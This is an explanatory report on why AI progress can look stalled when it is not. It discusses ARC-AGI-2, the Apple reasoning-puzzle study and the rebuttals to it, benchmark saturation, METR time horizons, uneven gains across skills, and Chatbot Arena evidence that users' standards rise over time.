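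### ARC-AGI-2 and a forecast for 2030

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best AI systems solved about 3% of the puzzles in May 2025, and the top score in July 2026 was 92.5%.

Before that jump, some people took the low scores as evidence about the distant future. In April 2025, a contributor to an online forum predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The contributor's first two reasons were that puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 showed how weak the leading models were, and that the models made major errors in everyday use, such as failing to see that an event in 2025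 could not have caused one in 2024. The contributor also gave reasons unrelated to mistakes, including that most experts forecast later dates for AGI and that AI had no clear effect on productivity.

In the discussion that followed, the contributor listed seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, that had all scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. This is much better evidence than a screenshot, because it compares several generations on one test. Other readers replied that newer reasoning models had scored slightly above zero, and that test designers often pick puzzles that current models can't do. A low score soon after such a test comes out partly results from that choice.

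A row of zeros can also hide steady improvement. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how. Take an invented test with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, and five models whose capability rises by 10 points each time:

| Capability | 125 | 135 | 145 | 155 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Someone who saw only the first two scores would think almost nothing was happening. But the zeros would look the same if capability had stopped rising at 125, so they are not evidence of hidden progress either.

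The contributor was right that the models of early 2025 were bad at these puzzles, but wrong to treat their flat scores as a sign of slow progress. The contributor had said in advance that a high score within a few years would show some progress towards AGI, but that no score, even 100%, would show that AGI had arrived. The rise to 92.5% therefore removes one argument for the forecast without refuting it. The error about 2024 and 2025 is not evidence either way unless someone turns it into a set of questions and tests successive models on them.

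### Errors that return in new forms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall, bases his case on kinds of error that recur in generation after generation of models, such as invented facts and faulty reasoning, rather than on any single mistake. He argues that these errors recur because neural networks (the type of program behind today's AI models) work well on problems similar to their training data but unreliably on others. If he is right, more data will increase the number of problems that models can solve, but they will still be unreliable on problems unlike those in the data.

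AI systems have a long record of such errors, going back to before ChatGPT. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a system that beat champions at trivia but placed Toronto in America, and programs that solved college-level maths but failed to add seven ones. Individual errors disappear and similar ones replace them, so fixing the strawberry question does little to answer Marcus.

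His argument is harder to test than a claim about one task. If critics choose new examples whenever models solve the old ones, they will always have a failure to show, whether or not the weakness is shrinking. Testing the argument requires a fixed set of unfamiliar problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones the next models will solve.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple came closer to such a test in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same:

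- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

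Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared the first two with versions that did not write out their reasoning.

The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, both fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models began to write less working as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had room to write much more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

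Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited much of it to the AI model Claude Opus. He made three main objections. First, a complete list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks. Second, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Third, when Lawsen asked models for a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

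In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable River Crossing ones. They replied that the collapse began with only seven or eight disks, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came before the token limit, but argued that models were cutting their answers short. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start. Shojaee and colleagues compared answering with a program to using software in an integration exam, where the student's answer may be right but the exam was meant to test something else.

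In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which supports Shojaee and colleagues. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little difficulty with boats for two, although the models in the Apple study had mostly failed at three pairs in such a boat. Whatever stopped those models did not stop all reasoning models of 2025.

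The word "collapse" may also suggest a firmer limit than the results support. Lawsen notes that if every step has the same chance of being right, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability multiplied by itself once for each step. Applied to the moves in Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers if 99% of moves are right | Perfect answers if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
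| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

In this simple model, a small, constant error rate produces a sudden drop in accuracy as disks are added. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per move changes the result at eight disks from almost certain failure to success three times out of four. Real AI systems do not fit the model perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, which suggests that its chance of error per move was not fixed.

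The Apple study is careful evidence about what some models could do in 2025. It tested models from about the same time on puzzles of different sizes, so its curves show how accuracy falls as the puzzles get harder but do not directly measure improvement over time. Giving the same puzzles to each new generation of models would show whether the number of disks at which accuracy collapses was rising from eight to nine, ten or twenty.

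### Performance and competence

The dispute over programs and lists of moves depends on an older distinction in cognitive science between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip.

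Firestone argues that researchers comparing people with machines should take more account of the fact that a failure doesn't always show a lack of knowledge or ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Similarly, some image-recognition programs label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". The programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given such a list often pick the same label.

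Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone describes a comparable case in AI, in which nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks chose between the same two labels as people did, so a restricted list of answers could not explain the failure.

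The reasoning models' record on Tower of Hanoi supports both sides. The short programs they wrote suggest they knew the method, but their errors when they had to give only a few moves at a time suggest they could not carry it out reliably. Someone who needs 255 correct moves has good reason to care more about the errors than about the programs.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging a machine against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For example, many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi puzzle would make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves. Researchers should give people the same task under the same conditions before calling a failure unlike anything a person would do.

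How soon a failure is likely to be fixed depends partly on whether the model lacks a competence or something kept it from using one it has. A developer can often remove an obstacle to performance by allowing longer answers or adding a tool, but a missing competence may require different training or a different method, and nobody can be sure when that will arrive.

### When a failure points to a limit

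A failure on one question could be a slip, a weakness that later models will overcome, or a limit of the current approach. A slip is the easiest to rule out, by asking varied versions of the question. A model that gets 95% of such questions right would almost never fail ten in a row, so ten failures show that the model is bad at the task. This does little to show whether later models will overcome the weakness, because a temporary weakness and a limit of the approach would both produce ten failures.

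Testing successive generations of AI models helps to show whether a weakness reflects a limit or is temporary. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it reflects a limit. If it does, each new generation has a 95% chance of failing the test. If the weakness is temporary, that chance is 60% when developers are working on the problem and 90% when they are not. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that each generation provides independent evidence.

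| Generations that have failed the same test | Belief in a limit if developers are working on it | Belief in a limit if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 61% | 24% |

If one generation of models fails at a task, that is very little evidence that progress has stalled. Failures across four generations are substantial evidence if developers were trying to fix the problem, but very little if nobody was. The test must also stay the same, since harder questions could keep scores low while the models improve.

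A failure can be much stronger evidence of a lasting limit when its cause is known, later models will share that cause, and they have no way around it. Tokenization was a reason to expect trouble with spelling, but models could still learn how tokens are spelled. Firestone describes another failure, whose cause could be removed. Many image-recognition networks labelled a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant, and some researchers took this as a basic difference from human vision. When others trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, the networks began to use shape.

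Failures on the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles have the best-understood cause. No future model will move six pairs across the river in a boat that holds three, because mathematicians have proved that it can't be done. People can't do it either, so the failure doesn't show a limit specific to AI. A failure indicates a limit on AI when it is systematic, persists for several generations of models on an unchanged test, and follows from a known cause within the AI that developers cannot easily remove.

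Invented facts meet part of this standard, because they are a familiar problem in every generation of chatbots and have a plausible cause. Language models learn to produce likely text, and a false date can look as likely as the true one when the training data rarely mention the event. But Axios found that accuracy has risen without reaching 100%, so models can still invent facts while doing so less often. Continued invention is good evidence against claims of perfect reliability. Showing a stall would require error rates for successive models on the same questions, with the same access to documents and web search.

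There are measurements of that kind for counting objects in pictures. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists counting among the simple-looking tasks that leading systems still struggle with, even though such systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. *UNICBench* (2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models on the same pictures. GPT-4o gave the exact number for 16.6% of them, o3 for 18.5% and GPT-5 for 16.8%. GPT-5 was off by an average of 54 objects, compared with 43 for GPT-4o.

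The failure is systematic and persisted from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to GPT-5's in August 2025. By the strict definition, OpenAI's models had stalled on this test, even while they were improving at mathematics and programming. The results are weaker evidence of a ceiling, because they do not identify a cause that later models must share or show how hard OpenAI was trying to improve this skill. The researchers also required a single number as the answer, and the average error on the hardest pictures was in the hundreds, so many of those pictures must contain crowds of objects that people would struggle to count too. GPT-5 was more than a year old by late 2026. Giving the same pictures to newer models, with and without tools for marking each object, would show whether the stall has continued and whether the models lack the skill or only the means to use it.

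## Why a better model can look the same

A chatbot can become much more capable without giving most people noticeably better answers. If the old version already handled nearly everything a person asked, the new one has few mistakes left to fix. That person could compare the two for an afternoon and find no difference, even if the new version is far better at tasks the old one usually failed.

Item response theory, the testing method that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) resembles, makes it possible to calculate the size of this effect. In its simplest version, the chance that a model completes a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

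P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the ECI formula with a slope of 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that is steepest where ability equals difficulty and the chance of success is 50%, and flattens towards 0% and 100%. An increase in ability therefore changes the success rate most on tasks the model gets right about half the time.

### An everyday prompt and a hard one

Suppose a new release is one unit more able than the last. The table compares an everyday prompt, which is well within the old model's ability, with a task just beyond it.

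| | Everyday prompt | Task near the old model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty, old model | 3 | −0.5 |
| Success rate, old model | 95.3% | 38% |
| Ability minus difficulty, new model | 4 | 0.5 |
| Success rate, new model | 98.2% | 62% |
| Prompts needed per model to detect the change | about 570 | about 60 |

The last row comes from a standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

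n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Together they come to about 7.85 when squared, so the two calculations are:

- Everyday prompt: 7.85 × (0.0452 + 0.0177) / 0.0294² ≈ 570
- Task near the limit: 7.85 × (0.235 + 0.235) / 0.245² ≈ 60

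One unit is a large step between releases. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six of Google's Gemini models the same 428 questions and analysed the answers on the same kind of scale. The steps from one model to the next ranged from about 0.5 to 1.2 units.

Almost everyone who compares two chatbots grades fewer than 570 answers from each. Suppose someone tries ten prompts of one kind on each model and counts the right answers.

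| Ten prompts per model | New model scores higher if it is one unit better | New model scores higher if it is no better | Likelihood ratio for "no better" when it does not score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 33% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Tasks near the old model's limit | 82% | 41% | 3.2 |

Seeing no improvement on ten everyday prompts is very little evidence that a new model hasn't improved, because that result is likely either way. The same result on ten hard tasks is moderate evidence. Both conclusions assume that every answer is either right or wrong and that the user judges both models by the same standard, although people's standards tend to rise.

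Tasks far too hard for both models also reveal little about which is better, because both fail almost every time. Some researchers therefore choose test questions to suit the model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats a question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a program that searches for questions a model passes about half the time.

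### Benchmarks that run out of hard questions

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, five models take two 100-question tests made up of the two kinds of prompt above. One test has 90 everyday questions and 10 hard ones, and the other has 10 everyday questions and 90 hard ones. Each model is exactly one unit better than the one before.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
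|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly everyday questions | 89.5% | 94.6% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Mostly hard questions | 43.5% | 65.8% | 83.5% | 93.1% | 97.4% |

On the first test, the gains shrink from about 5 points to less than 1. A chart of those scores would look as if progress were ending, although ability rose by the same amount every time. The second test stays useful for longer, but its gains also shrink as scores approach 100%.

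Estimates for real models also show that models of different capability can get nearly the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives capability values for OpenAI's o1 and o3 that imply scores of about 91% and 92% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences. It gives both OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 an expected score of 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

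Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They count a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far below that maximum, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation could come from a real limit in current models, or from noise or faults in the test.

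The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measured uncertainty. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected random error in that gap. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 94% on a test with 10,000 questions. Treating these as 100 questions gives a saturation index of 0.91 out of 1, while counting all 10,000 would give nearly zero. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

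Akhtar and colleagues also found that hiding the test questions did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but in a simple comparison by age, the difference could have been due to chance.

If a benchmark tests a skill properly, scores near the maximum mean that models have mastered that skill. Scores can also level off because errors in the benchmark deny models credit for correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives models real software problems to fix and runs automatic tests on their solutions. In a February 2026 audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

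In little more than a year, the best score on Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, went from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. At either end, improvements in a model change the score little. Tier 4 had 50 problems when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had by then corrected errors and reduced the set to 43 problems, but corrections alone are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

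A score of 97.6% leaves only about one problem in 43 unsolved. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A plot of the top score will now stay flat whether the next models are slightly or vastly better at mathematics.

A benchmark can also miss progress in the middle of its range. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed the questions from 25 benchmarks on a scale of difficulty and found large gaps between neighbouring questions. They proved that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not detect the change. Repeating the test doesn't help, because no question falls in that range. Adding three new questions to each benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

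New benchmarks can avoid the problem for a while by starting with harder tasks. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, the difficulty of the median task is about equal to the ability of the strongest agent. That agent should pass such a task half the time, and an agent one unit higher on the same scale should pass it 73% of the time.

### The limits of METR's tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but measuring it requires tasks long enough for the best models to fail. In this report's earlier example of a model with a one-hour horizon, halving the length of a task made it one unit easier. On that curve, doubling a model's horizon is the same as raising its ability by one unit.

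If the horizon doubles from 40 to 80 hours, success on five-hour tasks rises from 95.3% to 98.2%, as it did for the everyday prompt, while success on 57-hour tasks rises from 38% to 62%. If nearly all the tasks in a test take less than 16 hours, the horizon estimate depends on a handful of failures, and one badly written task can change it a lot.

In 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks could reliably measure. If METR had kept the same tasks and people had read "at least 16 hours" as "16 hours", even a better model released later would have seemed only to match Mythos.

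The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 gave models room to score higher again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with Newsroom America's four months for the original chart. These figures are second-hand, and the doubling times are too close to show that progress has sped up, but they are clearly inconsistent with a stall on this kind of task.

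The next few doublings will be harder to measure, because timing a skilled person on a month-long task could take a month. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's update that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Better at code, no better at prose

The explanation so far has treated ability as a single number that rises or falls for every task at once. Real releases often improve at some kinds of work and not at others. Someone who uses AI for only one kind may see no progress, or even a decline, when a model has improved overall.

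Developers' priorities are one cause. At a town hall in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "screwed up" the writing ability of GPT-5.2, its latest model. According to the technology news site Futurism, he said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that focusing on one thing sometimes leads it to neglect another. He hoped later versions would write much better than the earlier GPT-4.5. Futurism also described a review that found GPT-5.2 flatter in tone and worse at translation, and wrote that many non-technical users felt ChatGPT was hitting a wall.

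GPT-5.4 followed in March. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, the newsletter thezvi reported that many users found its writing much better and could use it for editing that earlier models had done badly, but judged that it was "not a step change in core general capabilities". A novelist could therefore have seen the writing get worse in January and much better in March, though neither change reflected the progress of AI as a whole. The reports are users' impressions, not a controlled test, but they fit Altman's explanation that the writing had been poor because of a choice of priorities rather than a limit of the technology.

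Training methods also favour some skills. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the result. As Newsroom America explains, it has produced large gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

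Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, measured uneven progress across the six Gemini models. They wrote new tests modelled on a standard human intelligence test. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Gemini model | Vocabulary | Algebra puzzles in words | Algebra puzzles in pictures | Finding what is missing from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
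| 1.5 Flash | 95.7 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.1 |
| 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 61.5 | 28.2 | 55.1 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98.4 | 87.2 | 69.2 | 53.1 |
| 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 89.7 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| 3.0 Flash | 98.4 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 69.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 79.6 |

The first three models were equally good at finding the missing part of a picture, while their scores on algebra puzzles written in words nearly doubled. Someone who tested only pictures would have seen no improvement across three models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe this kind of visual skill as "largely stagnant" and suggest that the models' design may be holding it back. But the score then rose with each of the next three models, from 53% to 80%, so the plateau was temporary. The test had only 49 pictures, so each score could easily be off by 10 points or more.

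Vocabulary illustrates the ceiling effect. Mistakes fell from 8 to 1 in 184 questions, which raised the score by only 4 points. On the scale of the item response curve, that is a gain of about 2.1 units, compared with 1.2 units for the 26-point rise on missing parts. The vocabulary estimate is very rough because it depends on so few mistakes, but the small rise in the score doesn't show that vocabulary barely improved.

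Scores can also fall from one release to the next. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models find faults in engineering requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. The main test used 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had agreed on which of nine quality criteria each requirement broke. Each model took the test 100 times, and the table gives the median share of those faults that it found.

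| OpenAI model | Faults found | Anthropic model | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% |

An engineer who used only OpenAI's models would have seen no improvement after GPT-5, released in August 2025, while one who used only Anthropic's would have seen great improvement over much the same period, from a very low start. GPT-5 also found more faults than its successors in a second set of 20 requirements, so its lead was not limited to the first set. GPT-5's 47% was still the best result on the main test, which is evidence that progress in this one skill stalled for a time across both companies. The cause is unclear, because Shefa and colleagues used one simple prompt throughout and nothing in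 the study indicates that either company was trying to improve this skill.

Some releases mainly reduce the price. In thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 models, most of OpenAI's benchmark charts show its models and Anthropic's reaching similar top scores, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose which charts to publish, so the charts probably favor its models. A lower price is an improvement, but someone who compares only the answers will miss it.

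### Tasks most people never try

In January 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely responded to a wave of articles claiming that AI had hit a wall. He argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had moved out of most people's sight. In June 2023, the best model barely beat random guessing on the hardest questions in a PhD-level science test. By September 2024, o1 had outscored human experts on them. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most people don't do graduate-level science or repair large software projects, so they had no occasion to see either improvement.

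Lovely conceded that these gains might amount to a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He also had to remove a reference to a paper that MIT later retracted. The argument does not depend on that paper, because the benchmark scores are enough to show that people could miss large gains on specialised tasks. The scores do not show whether those gains were speeding up science.

In the item response example, how much a better model helps depends on a person's mix of tasks. If 98 of every 100 prompts are everyday ones and 2 are near the old model's limit, a model that is one unit better gives about 3 more good answers per hundred. For a programmer whose prompts are split evenly between the two kinds, it gives about 14 more.

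Evidence from 2026 suggests that most people still use AI mainly for simple tasks. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, a column from August 2026, argues that a model can become much more powerful while most people's experience of it hardly changes. It cites a global survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC, in which 14% used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents. Agents do the kind of long task that METR's horizon measures, so most of the workers surveyed had little chance to see that kind of progress. The survey can't show whether they would have noticed it if they had used agents.

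The public also can't try some of the most capable models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic document gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could defend the view that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

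METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking this estimate. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### Whether unnoticed gains matter

People who can't tell a new model from the old one may reasonably ask why the improvement matters. Part of the answer is that a model can become more capable without becoming more useful to a particular person. Usefulness also depends on which tasks the person has, how long the answers take to check and whether the model understands what the person wants. Someone who uses a chatbot in place of a search engine and sees no difference has a good reason not to pay for an upgrade, but that experience is weak evidence that the most capable models have stopped improving.

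A gain too small for one person to notice can still matter to a company. If a customer service system answers a million routine questions a day, raising its success rate from 95.3% to 98.2% cuts the number of wrong answers from about 47,000 to 18,000. The gain also grows when a task has many steps, as it did for the moves in Tower of Hanoi. If an agent must get 50 steps right in a row, the same improvement at each step raises its chance of finishing from 9% to 40%, a difference that someone who saw only single answers would have little reason to expect.

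Benchmark gains do not always lead to equal gains in real work. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and data from Google to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a model with a week-long horizon can replace a week of an employee's work. But OpenAI's estimates for real research tasks also rose substantially between March and October 2026, so his evidence does not show that the gains are useless.

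The Anthropic study also suggests that output rises by less than individual workers expect. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR estimated a far lower overall speed-up and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. If that is right, improvements that most chatbot users never noticed were already helping Anthropic build its next models.

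## Why the same answer is judged more harshly over time

Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it "got dumber". Sometimes they are right, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2024), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, documented this by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got better at the same task. A new release can also be worse than the last at one kind of work, as GPT-5.2 was at writing.

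People's standards change too. Someone delighted by a chatbot's first poem may find the hundredth dull, even if it is just as good. In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot or the user has changed, because people also ask different questions as they learn what AI can do. To separate the two, researchers would need to keep a model unchanged and have people judge it for months without knowing which model it is.

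### Votes on models that never changed

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses such data from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and then votes for one, calls a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Many models on the site were frozen, meaning their developers had published them as fixed versions. Some were dated versions of commercial models, such as gpt-4-0314, and others could be downloaded by anyone. Chen and colleagues excluded names that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. This left 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

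They describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept:

the voter says "both are bad" if max(q₁, q₂) < r

A voter rejects both answers if neither meets their threshold, and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose that two answers deserve 5 and 7 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 6 chooses the second answer, but a voter with a threshold of 8 rejects both, although the second is still better. If newer models then give answers worth 7 and 9, the voter with a threshold of 8 chooses the second.

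For a given pair of models, voters may reject more answers because they raise their standards or because they look more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues call both becoming "pickier". Voters may also reject more because the answers get worse, for example if people ask harder questions.

When each pair was compared only with itself over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share of these votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Few pairs stayed on the site that long, and half of the votes were on pairs that people judged for about two months or less. For pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

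Voters' preferences between the two models changed much less. When they chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 this share showed no trend, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. If voters had started clicking carelessly, the stronger model's share would have moved towards half. In 2023 its share fell by as much as 9 points, but the site had few votes then.

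Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023. Anyone who measured progress by this rejection rate would have concluded that chatbots had not improved in 15 months.

By August 2024, voters were about 18 points more likely to reject a given frozen pair than in May 2023. Rejections might therefore have reached roughly 37% if the site had kept its original models, but better models kept them near 20%.

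### Whether the voters or their questions changed

To check whether rejections rose only because sceptics had replaced early enthusiasts, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who used the site for at least a month. They found that the same voter's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Later arrivals were also harsher. For each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be a rejection.

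However, the records identify voters by network address. Many people at a university may share one address, and one person may use several. Votes from the same address became harsher over time, which is good but imperfect evidence that individual voters did.

The researchers also tested whether the questions, the models or the website could explain the rise.

| Votes included or factors held constant | Possible cause tested | Rise in rejections, points a month |
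|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | None | 1.71 |
| Language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompt held constant | Harder questions | 1.57 |
| Only easy English prompts without follow-up questions | Harder questions | 1.30 |
| Only prompts that many visitors used | Harder questions | 1.61 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | Hidden changes to models | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | Hidden changes to models | 1.16 |
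| Only trends between one change to the voting page and the next | Changes to the website | 1.03 |

Rejections rose in every test, so no single cause in the table explains the whole trend. The result for common prompts is weak evidence because its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 3.5 points.

Harder questions are still the most plausible alternative explanation. The data contain only labels such as "complexity" and "problem solving", not the prompts or answers. A visitor in 2024 who had seen the strawberry screenshots might have asked the models to count letters. If more visitors tried such tricks over time, rejections would rise even among prompts labelled easy. The measured features of prompts also explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so holding them constant does little to rule out harder questions as the cause.

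Chen and colleagues estimated how important unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be to explain the whole rise. If these features were as closely linked to the rise as the measured ones, the measured and unmeasured features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could easily explain part of it.

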